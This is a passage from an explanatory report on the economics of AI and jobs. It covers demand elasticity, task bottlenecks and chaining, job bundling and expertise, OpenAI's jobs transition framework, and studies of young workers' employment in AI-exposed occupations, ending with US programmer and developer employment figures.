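When AI saves time on a task, an employer can cut staff, or keep everyone and sell more. An exposure score cannot show which will happen, because that depends on whether customers will buy more and on what work AI leaves for people to do.

### How much more customers buy

Suppose designers spend half their working time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. A brochure then needs 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the labour it needed before. If customers ordered the same number of brochures, a quarter of the jobs would disappear. But brochures would cost less to make, so customers might order more.

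How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls as far as the labour, to 0.75 of its old level, customers buy 0.75 to the power −ε times as many brochures, where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity. Employment is the number of brochures multiplied by the labour in each:

$$0.75^{-\varepsilon} \times 0.75 = 0.75^{1-\varepsilon}$$

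| Elasticity | Brochures sold | Designers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% more | 13% fewer |
| 1 | 33% more | No change |
| 2 | 78% more | 33% more |

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule that a 1 per cent rise in productivity changes employment by about ε − 1 per cent. The rule assumes that wages stay the same, that people still do part of the work, and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. If a design studio keeps its old prices, its sales do not rise and it needs a quarter fewer designers, whatever the elasticity. Workers may also not use the saved time to produce more. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a software engineer who spends less time on documentation and routine debugging and uses the saved time to refine a tool they enjoy working on.

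The example also treats the designer's labour as the whole cost of the product. If design makes up a quarter of the cost of a packaged food, the saving lowers the food's price by about 6 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the manufacturer sells 14 per cent more packets. If each packet still needs the same amount of design, the number of designers falls by 15 per cent, even though demand for the food is elastic.

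Bessen's historical cases show that elasticity can change greatly as a product gets cheaper:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Bessen argues that people value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth was expensive they bought a first set of clothes, and as it got cheaper they also bought curtains. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts barely raised sales. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade caused some of that loss, and Bessen calls his estimates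 of how strongly demand responded to price very rough, but they fell so far that the pattern is hard to dispute.

Graphic design has customers at both ends of this curve. A café that has never paid for a logo might do so at a lower price, while a supermarket that already commissions every leaflet it needs probably won't order many more. Designers also face a risk that the cotton mills did not, which is that customers can do the work themselves. If the café's owner makes a menu with an image generator, more design gets made but no designer is hired.

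### The work that AI does not speed up

If AI leaves half of a job untouched, output per worker cannot more than double, however fast AI does the other half. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, output per worker rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If half the work in a job is exposed, doubling the speed of that half raises output by a third. Making it ten times as fast raises output by only 82 per cent, because the other half takes as long as before.

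A bottleneck limits how much employment can change in either direction. If AI did half of a job instantly, employment would fall by 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and double at an elasticity of 2. Code review can be a bottleneck for programmers. If it takes a quarter of their week and AI does everything else instantly, their output can at most quadruple. It will rise less if agents' code takes longer to review than a colleague's.

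Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which doing one task badly spoils the rest. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity *a*, and the value of the output is all the qualities multiplied together. If AI takes over *k* tasks and does each with quality θ (theta), the worker has more time for the others. Output rises if

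$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k} > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

If a magazine writer has eight hours and spends two each on research, interviews, drafting and checking, and *a* is 1, each task has a quality of 2 and the article is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI does the drafting, the writer can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three tasks, and their qualities multiply to about 19. The AI's draft needs a quality of only 0.84, or 42 per cent of the writer's own, for the article to be worth as much as before.

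The figure is so low because the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. An interview that lasts a third longer is not necessarily a third better, and if the extra time added nothing, the AI would have to draft as well as the writer. The model is more convincing for a rushed reporter who now makes two phone calls and could make five.

Automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, so Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt AI for several tasks at once. Adding up the exposed tasks one at a time does not account for this.

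### The order of the tasks

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that two jobs with identical tasks can differ in how much they use AI. In their model, a worker who gives AI a single step has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one, but AI has to get every step right or start again. The expected time for such a chain is

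$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

where *t* is the time it takes to instruct the AI once and check the final result, and each *q* is the chance that AI gets that step right.

One of their examples has four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to instruct the AI and check its work, and the AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand, or 3.5 minutes to instruct and check, and the AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Doing one easy step with AI takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average, so the worker is better off doing it by hand.

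If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker uses no AI and needs 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the whole job takes about 24 minutes. Both arrangements would get the same exposure score, although AI does half the steps in the second and none in the first.

Small improvements in AI can also change how people work quite suddenly. With the easy steps together, the worker would still do everything by hand if AI succeeded at each 61 per cent of the time, but at 62 per cent it would make sense to hand over both. A chain of AI steps can even include one that a person does better, because stopping for the person would add a check.

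Much of a programmer's work suits such chains. An agent can find a fault, change the code, run the tests and fix what fails before anyone looks at the result. A designer's work is interrupted more often because the client may have to approve the concept, then the layout, then the proof. Programmers could therefore use AI for more of their work than designers with the same score.

In their model, Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. Neither assumption holds for code with a hidden security flaw. They point out that chains still save time if checking takes somewhat longer with each added step, but this doesn't address cases where the reviewer misses the flaw.

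Records of Claude use fit the theory. The tasks people give to AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed tasks, AI does less of the work in those where the exposed tasks are scattered. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues used a language model to estimate it. They found similar patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

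### Jobs that an employer can split

A firm that wants AI to do one task alone has to separate that task from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task alone while a person does the other. The job gets narrower, and workers can end up worse off if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks are too costly to separate, so AI helps a person who still does the whole job, and workers keep more of the revenue.

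According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks stay together in one job when someone has to coordinate them closely, when doing one teaches a worker something useful for another, or when an employer can judge only the combined result. Its example is radiology, which is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases.

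Writers' jobs include both strong and weak bundles of tasks. A reporter who conducted an interview knows which question made the source hesitate, and that helps when writing the story. A freelance copywriter who receives a product's specifications from a shop and sends back a hundred words has a much weaker bundle, because the shop can give the same specifications to a model without changing anyone else's job.

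Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. An advertising agency might keep the creative director, who has to understand the client to judge the copy, but stop hiring juniors to write first drafts.

### Who can still do the job

Automation also changes how many people are qualified for the work that remains. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018:

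| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping and left them with problems that require training. Fewer people could do that work, so pay rose and employment fell. Computers took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, such as working out prices, and left them with counting and stocking shelves. More people could do the job, so employment rose and pay fell.

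In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of the task descriptions, on the theory that describing specialised work takes rarer words. Pay rose by 18 per cent when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

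Demand could also explain part of the contrast. Perhaps accounting clerks became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming an elasticity above 1, but they accept it as a plausible alternative. Growth in warehousing could explain the extra inventory clerks, though that growth alone should have raised their pay.

The same task can be easy for one worker and require expertise from another. Autor and Thompson's example is proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. In software engineering, they argue, AI takes over routine code and debugging, which leaves senior engineers more time for design and should raise their pay. Writing working code was junior engineers' main marketable skill, so they expect entry-level pay to fall, while employment may rise as people with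 less technical training enter the field.

The second half of that prediction holds only if there is work for the newcomers to do. Inventory clerks, for example, still had shelves to stock. But if a senior engineer can give an agent the work that used to go to a junior, lower requirements may not create any junior jobs. Employers would then also have fewer junior positions in which to train future seniors, a problem Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships and similar schemes could solve.

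### When AI does nearly everything

These mechanisms protect workers much less if AI does nearly all of a job. Gans discusses a remark from May 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people busy.

Demand can grow that much, as it did for cotton, but elasticity tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. Suppose elasticity is 2 until the price has halved and 0.5 after that. Employment doubles as the price halves, but if the price keeps falling to a tenth of its original level, employment ends up 11 per cent below where it started. A hiring boom in the first years of AI would therefore not show that the jobs are safe.

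The last human task may also be the one an employer most wants to automate. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if the task is the last one. A reader's comment under the article adds that workers could become more and more valuable until they are suddenly not needed. Once AI can do the whole job, Bessen's rule no longer applies, because selling more of the product creates no work for people.

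Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously for the whole economy. They point to chess, where teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until adding a person no longer improved the computer's play. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs fundamentally like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

History gives some reason to expect new work. About 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Bessen found that of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But the machines of those decades nearly always did only part of a job, so this record is weak evidence about AI that does all of it. The new jobs also tend to go to people other than those who lost the old ones.

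This argument applies to a particular job once AI can do the few tasks that the job consists of, even if people still outperform it at other things. Writing product descriptions is already close to that point. Freelance design as a whole was far from it in mid-2026, when the best agent produced acceptable work on about a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### OpenAI's framework

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, combines exposure with two of these considerations, whether the work still needs a person and how demand responds to lower prices. OpenAI published the framework in April. It sells the technology in question and has an interest in persuading governments that the change is manageable. The framework sorts more than 900 American occupations into four groups:

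| Group | Exposure | Need for a person | Growth in demand | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | High | Weak | Too small or unclear | 18% |
| Will reorganise | High | Strong | Too small | 24% |
| Could grow with AI | High | Varies | Large enough | 12% |
| Less immediate change | No clear combination | No clear combination | No clear combination | 46% |

Exposure comes from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. A job counts as needing a person if it involves physical work, if someone must be accountable for it, legally or otherwise, or if its value depends on a relationship, as in teaching. A customer's general preference for talking to a human does not count.

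The elasticities are the weakest part. OpenAI had its own GPT-5.4 models read each occupation's O*NET description and estimate how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond says the estimates are largely consistent with published research, but gives comparisons only for manual work and teaching. For teachers, the models estimated 0.3 to 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond acknowledges that the estimates cannot replace causal evidence and that the framework does not account for where a job's bottlenecks are.

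Graphic designers and software developers have some of the highest estimated demand elasticities, and editors are in the middle. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reports that, in the study, editing is among the work most at risk, technical writing is expected to reorganise, and graphic design and software engineering could grow. Richmond warns that if AI makes output cheap enough, even elastic demand may not prevent job losses.

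OpenAI stresses that the groups are not forecasts, and repeats this in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*. It also classifies programmers inconsistently. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary of the same framework, gives software developers as an example of jobs that will reorganise, a group that may lose workers, rather than jobs that could grow. Under Bessen's rule, an elasticity of 0.9 instead of 1.1 would turn a gain in jobs into a loss, and a language model's estimate is unlikely to be that precise.

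## Estimating employment effects from exposure scores

Since demand and the mix of tasks can push employment either way, economists have looked for the effect of AI in payrolls, unemployment claims and household surveys. Most of their studies compare occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have found little sign of mass job losses in the United States. Young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations, and the main dispute is about how much of that loss AI caused.

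### The before-and-after method

Exposed jobs can shrink for ordinary reasons, such as a recession. To allow for this, researchers subtract the change in less exposed jobs over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If *E* is employment in exposed occupations and *U* is employment in less exposed ones, both set to 100 at the start, the estimate is

$$(E_{\text{after}} - 100) - (U_{\text{after}} - 100)$$

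Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. The estimate is the difference between these changes, −21 percentage points. They express it as a shortfall of 19 per cent. If employment in each group started at 100, it ended at 89 in the more exposed occupations, which is 19 per cent less than the 110 it would have reached by keeping pace with the less exposed ones. About half of this gap is a loss of existing jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

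The difference measures the effect of AI only if several things are true:

- Without AI, both groups of occupations would have followed the same path. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the paths matched in earlier years.
- Nothing else hit exposed occupations harder at the same time.
- AI did not change employment in the comparison group. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a care assistant instead, one group shrinks and the other grows, so the gap overstates the loss.
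- AI began to matter at about the chosen date.

The first condition is hard to meet because exposed workers differ from others in many ways, and many economic changes affect the two groups differently. In their Anthropic study, Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT appeared, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

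The date is also debatable. Programmers could buy GitHub's Copilot in June 2022, before ChatGPT made language models famous. Employers may also react before they use AI much. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes a Federal Reserve report in which an IT services firm had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". Fairlie and Wu, however, suggest in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effect on new graduates to be detectable.

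### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP, limited to firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings and treats the top two fifths as exposed.

Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment grew by about 10 per cent. The decline among the youngest workers barely affects the total because they make up less than a tenth of the sample.

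Employers reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly diverged, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The study's best-known figure has changed several times. The first version reported a 13 per cent relative fall, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16 per cent using data to September 2025. Both estimates adjusted for events that affected a whole firm. The 2026 version's figure of 19 per cent doesn't, so the rise from 16 to 19 doesn't measure how much the gap has grown. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the unadjusted measure because it requires no modelling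 choices. They also report that the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive after they improved their data processing.

Their most specific evidence for an effect of AI is that the decline depends on how people use AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of Claude to automate work. Use of Claude to help workers had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49. The decline among exposed young workers was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce either pattern, although states that use AI heavily may have other things in common, such as a large technology industry.

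The result may not apply to the whole economy. ADP's sample has few very small firms, so it could miss young people who found work at start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points at ADP but 2.2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

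The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fell in ADP's data and rose a great deal in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of this difference. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points, still much smaller than ADP's. ADP's payroll figures are therefore more convincing for office industries than as an estimate for all young Americans.

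### Signs of decline before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue that conditions in AI-exposed jobs began to worsen too early for language models to be the main cause. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Of these groups, construction was the least exposed to AI, and computer and mathematical work was the most exposed.

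Workers in exposed groups normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. This advantage grew during the pandemic, when many of them could work from home, and then shrank sharply from early 2022. In most places, their risk rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards, near its pre-pandemic level.

Frank and colleagues then added interest rates to their statistical model. Before this change, exposure appeared to have a large effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release. Once the model allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, that effect was no longer significant, and including it barely improved the model's fit.

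This shows that the date of ChatGPT's release explains nothing further in these data once interest rates are accounted for, but it does not show that interest rates caused the rise. Rates went up in 2022 and 2023 while AI was also spreading, so their effects are easy to confuse in a model. The claims data also miss many new graduates, who often cannot claim benefits because they have not yet had a job.

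Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to cover that group. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in highly exposed jobs, and this shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. They were also less likely to start in highly paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

The end date of the records made another of Frank and colleagues' results misleading. The records ended in December 2024, so the later classes had less time to find work. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of the usual pattern. The reversal disappeared when the researchers gave every class the same 12 months to find work.

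They think their findings and the payroll study conflict less than they appear to, because the payroll gap widened gradually instead of opening suddenly in November 2022. The gap did widen gradually, but slow adoption of AI would also produce that pattern, so the lack of a sudden break is weak evidence that AI had no effect. A decline that starts in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, is good evidence that something else contributed.

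### Other explanations and the replies

The table lists the main criticisms of the payroll study with the replies from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Each gap is the difference in employment growth between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records since 2018. Without controls, the gap is 17.9 points.

| Explanation | Why it could matter | Reply |
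|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT | The gap is 17.8 points after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates |
| Technology hiring after the pandemic | Technology firms hired heavily and then cut back | The gap is almost unchanged without computer occupations and slightly smaller without technology firms |
| Earlier trends | Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020 and then lost ground | They were back at their earlier relative position by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below it |
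| Remote work | It may harm young workers' prospects, and many exposed jobs allow it | The gap is 15.2 or 17.3 points, depending on how they measure remote work |
| Education | Exposed jobs employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons | The gap falls to 9.1 points, but education may be one of the ways AI has its effect |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' reply on interest rates is weaker than the number makes it seem. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

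Researchers disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and employment is due to remote work. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data, and exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, and remote work cannot easily explain that slowdown.

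Education is the most serious difficulty. With controls for interest rates, remote work and education, the gap is 8.0 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so researchers have few unexposed graduate jobs for comparison. If language models mainly replace what people learn from textbooks, controlling for education would remove part of the real effect, but the smaller estimate is closer to the truth if the market for graduates weakened for other reasons.

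Occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates offer a partial test of two other explanations. Within this group, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. A weak graduate market cannot explain that difference. The difference also counts against the idea that employment fell in exposed jobs only because people enter them after university, which makes employment in their early twenties depend more on new hiring.

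### Why software developers are a difficult case

Young software developers are the most often cited of the workers whose employment fell in the ADP data, but they are poor evidence for an effect of AI because nearly every other explanation applies to them too. According to Frank and colleagues, job advertisements for developers peaked in early 2022, after unusually heavy hiring in the pandemic, and then dropped sharply. In the same year, a change in US tax law required firms to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Frank and colleagues present the tax change only as a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect.

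Nationally, unemployment risk in computer and mathematical work began to rise before ChatGPT was released. In a few states, including California and Washington, it increased after the release, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

Pay data are also inconclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT, though the difference later narrowed. Firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the younger group's average pay even if no individual's pay increased.

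### Unemployment in the wider workforce

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with the 30 per cent who have none. They found no significant change in the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have shown a rise in exposed workers' unemployment from 3 to 6 per cent, but it could have missed a rise of less than a point.

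Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring, because a graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation to report. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Relative to unexposed occupations, the rate at which they started jobs in highly exposed ones was 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result is barely statistically significant, but it agrees with the payroll data on hiring. They found no such fall among older workers.

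Dominski and Lee used the same survey with a different index and found a much larger effect. According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee associate 10 more points of exposure with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. If that held across the whole scale, employment in an occupation scoring 30 points higher would have fallen by 17 to 26 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the ADP data, in which total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew.

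In a more recent paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, Kaymak (2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Exposed workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs faster.

Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, also found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that job finding fell most for exposed workers with stable employment histories. But less exposed workers account for about half of the total fall since mid-2023, so much of the slowdown must have a broader cause. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

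The Budget Lab at Yale studies whether AI has changed the mix of occupations across the whole labour market. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that they found broad stability in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the Lab's later tracking shows changes similar to those during the spread of computers and the internet, though somewhat sharper in the first months. This is good evidence against a general upheaval. We can infer little from it about young workers, because an occupation can keep its share of employment while employers replace beginners with experienced staff.

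### Graduates, earnings and actual users

Studies of recent graduates also disagree. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, score university subjects by the jobs their graduates used to take. This method includes graduates who never get a job in their field, whom a count by occupation would miss. The Census Bureau's September version reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and that their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

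Fairlie and Wu, by contrast, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed was nearly two points higher overall, but it did not rise significantly either.

Both results could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so it would dilute an effect limited to the most exposed subjects. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed.

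Humlum and Vestergaard studied actual chatbot use in Denmark by combining surveys with administrative records. According to Frank and colleagues, a second wave of the data shows nearly universal use in workplaces that support it, but no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users already had different wages before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison between them would have included a difference that AI did not cause. The finding is reassuring about people in work, but firms could be hiring fewer beginners even if employees' earnings are stable.

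Using a usage-based index can also lead to different findings about pay. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Claude data in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment, nearly the opposite of the ADP result. However, they combined workers of all ages, so they could easily have missed a fall in employment among the youngest.

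### How well scores predict outcomes

Exposure scores are poor predictors of employment changes in individual occupations, even where the average differences between more and less exposed occupations are large. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 rose in about 60 per cent of the least exposed fifth of occupations and in about 30 per cent of the most exposed fifth. Predicting a fall for every occupation in the most exposed fifth would therefore have been wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

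In 2025 Frank and co-authors tested how well a decade of exposure indices explained the risk of unemployment. Lund and colleagues report that single indices did badly and sometimes contradicted each other. A weighted combination of five indices explained 29.8 per cent of the variation between occupations. Adding this combination to education, skills and region raised the explained share by 18 percentage points, to 75.5 per cent.

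The combination is clearly better than any one index, but it has not yet been shown to forecast successfully. It needs a test on later data because the researchers gave more weight to the most informative scores. It may also work partly because it distinguishes between types of jobs. Exposed occupations had lower unemployment than construction long before language models existed, and an index can reflect that difference without measuring any effect of AI.

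Earlier forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known index that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

### A checklist for claims that exposed jobs are falling

- Is the fall in the number of jobs, or only relative to other occupations?
- Which ages does it cover, and did older workers in the same occupations lose jobs too?
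- Did the decline start before the date that the study treats as the arrival of AI? A chart that begins in 2022 cannot show this.
- Do the comparison jobs employ people with similar education and pay?
- Does the result hold with another exposure index, and in data from other employers?
- Did employers dismiss people, or hire fewer?
- If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?

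## What has happened to programmers

Computer programmers have the highest score in Anthropic's index of observed exposure, at 75 per cent. The official US count of programmers has fallen by 40 per cent since 2021, but the count of software developers, who do much of the same work and use AI about as often, rose by 24 per cent over the same four years.

The latest count, for May 2025, is in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). May 2021 is a good starting point because, according to BLS, those estimates were the first in which all survey responses used the current occupational titles. Pay is the annual mean, not adjusted for inflation.

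| Occupation | Jobs, May 2021 | Jobs, May 2025 | Change | Pay, May 2021 | Pay, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 152,610 | 92,230 | −40% | $96,650 | $105,170 | +9% |
| Software developers | 1,364,180 | 1,687,890 | +24% | $120,990 | $148,100 | +22% |
| Web developers | 84,820 | 70,190 | −17% | $81,320 | $98,770 | +21% |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 190,120 | 186,740 | −2% | $97,710 | $111,490 | +14% |
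| All occupations | 140.9 million | 155.5 million | +10% | $58,260 | $69,770 | +20% |

These counts leave out the self-employed and are slow to reflect change. Each estimate pools six rounds of an employer survey over three years, so half the rounds behind the May 2025 figures date from November 2023 or earlier. Coding agents became widely available only in 2025, so the official figures cover the years of chatbots and code completion but almost none of the period in which agents have been widely available.

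### Why two similar titles moved apart

Officially, programmers write code and developers decide what to build. Language models are better at writing code, which could explain why programmers have fared worse than developers. But Bick and colleagues found that about four in five workers in each occupation use AI, so the difference must come from how AI affects each job or from something other than AI.

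Programmer employment also began falling long before language models appeared. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the government's household survey, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007, a fall of 30 per cent. According to Fortune (2025), programmer employment in that survey peaked above 700,000 in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about half that, the lowest level since 1980.

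Half of 700,000 is still nearly four times the number of programmers that employers report. Self-employment explains part of the gap, but BLS estimates that only 6 per cent of programmers are self-employed. Most of the gap presumably arises because people who write code call themselves programmers while their employers call them developers. BLS expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers.

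Since 2021, the number of programmers has fallen by 60,380 and the number of developers has risen by 323,710. Relabelling programmers as developers could explain all of the decline but less than a fifth of the growth. Combined employment in the two occupations grew by 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all occupations.

Programmers' pay rose by less than half as much as the average worker's. This could be because employers wanted fewer programmers, or because the best-paid programmers became developers, which would lower the average pay of those who remained.

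### Vacancies and hiring

Job postings are more up to date than the official counts, and they look worse for developers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that in June 2026 US software postings were 27.5 per cent below their February 2020 level, while postings overall were back to theirs. Software postings had still risen by almost 15 per cent since late February 2025, while postings overall had fallen by 7 per cent.

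The rebound began at about the time Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Indeed Hiring Lab calls this a coincidence "that cannot be ignored", but warns that correlation is not causation. Its better evidence is that the pattern extends beyond software. From May 2022 to May 2026, job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last of those four years they generally recovered most in those same occupations. Using exposure scores to predict further losses in that last year would therefore have given the wrong result.

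Hiring looks worse than the postings. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) uses private data on job changes to count about 113,000 software engineers hired in the United States in the year to April 2026. The number has fallen every year since its peak of 239,000 in 2022. Rachitsky finds that engineering vacancies at technology companies grew by only 2.5 per cent over the past year and are now lower than in March.

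Since January 2024 those vacancies have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. But the vacancies are worldwide and the hires are American, so some of the missing hires may have been made in other countries. Some vacancies may also be advertisements that employers are in no hurry to fill.

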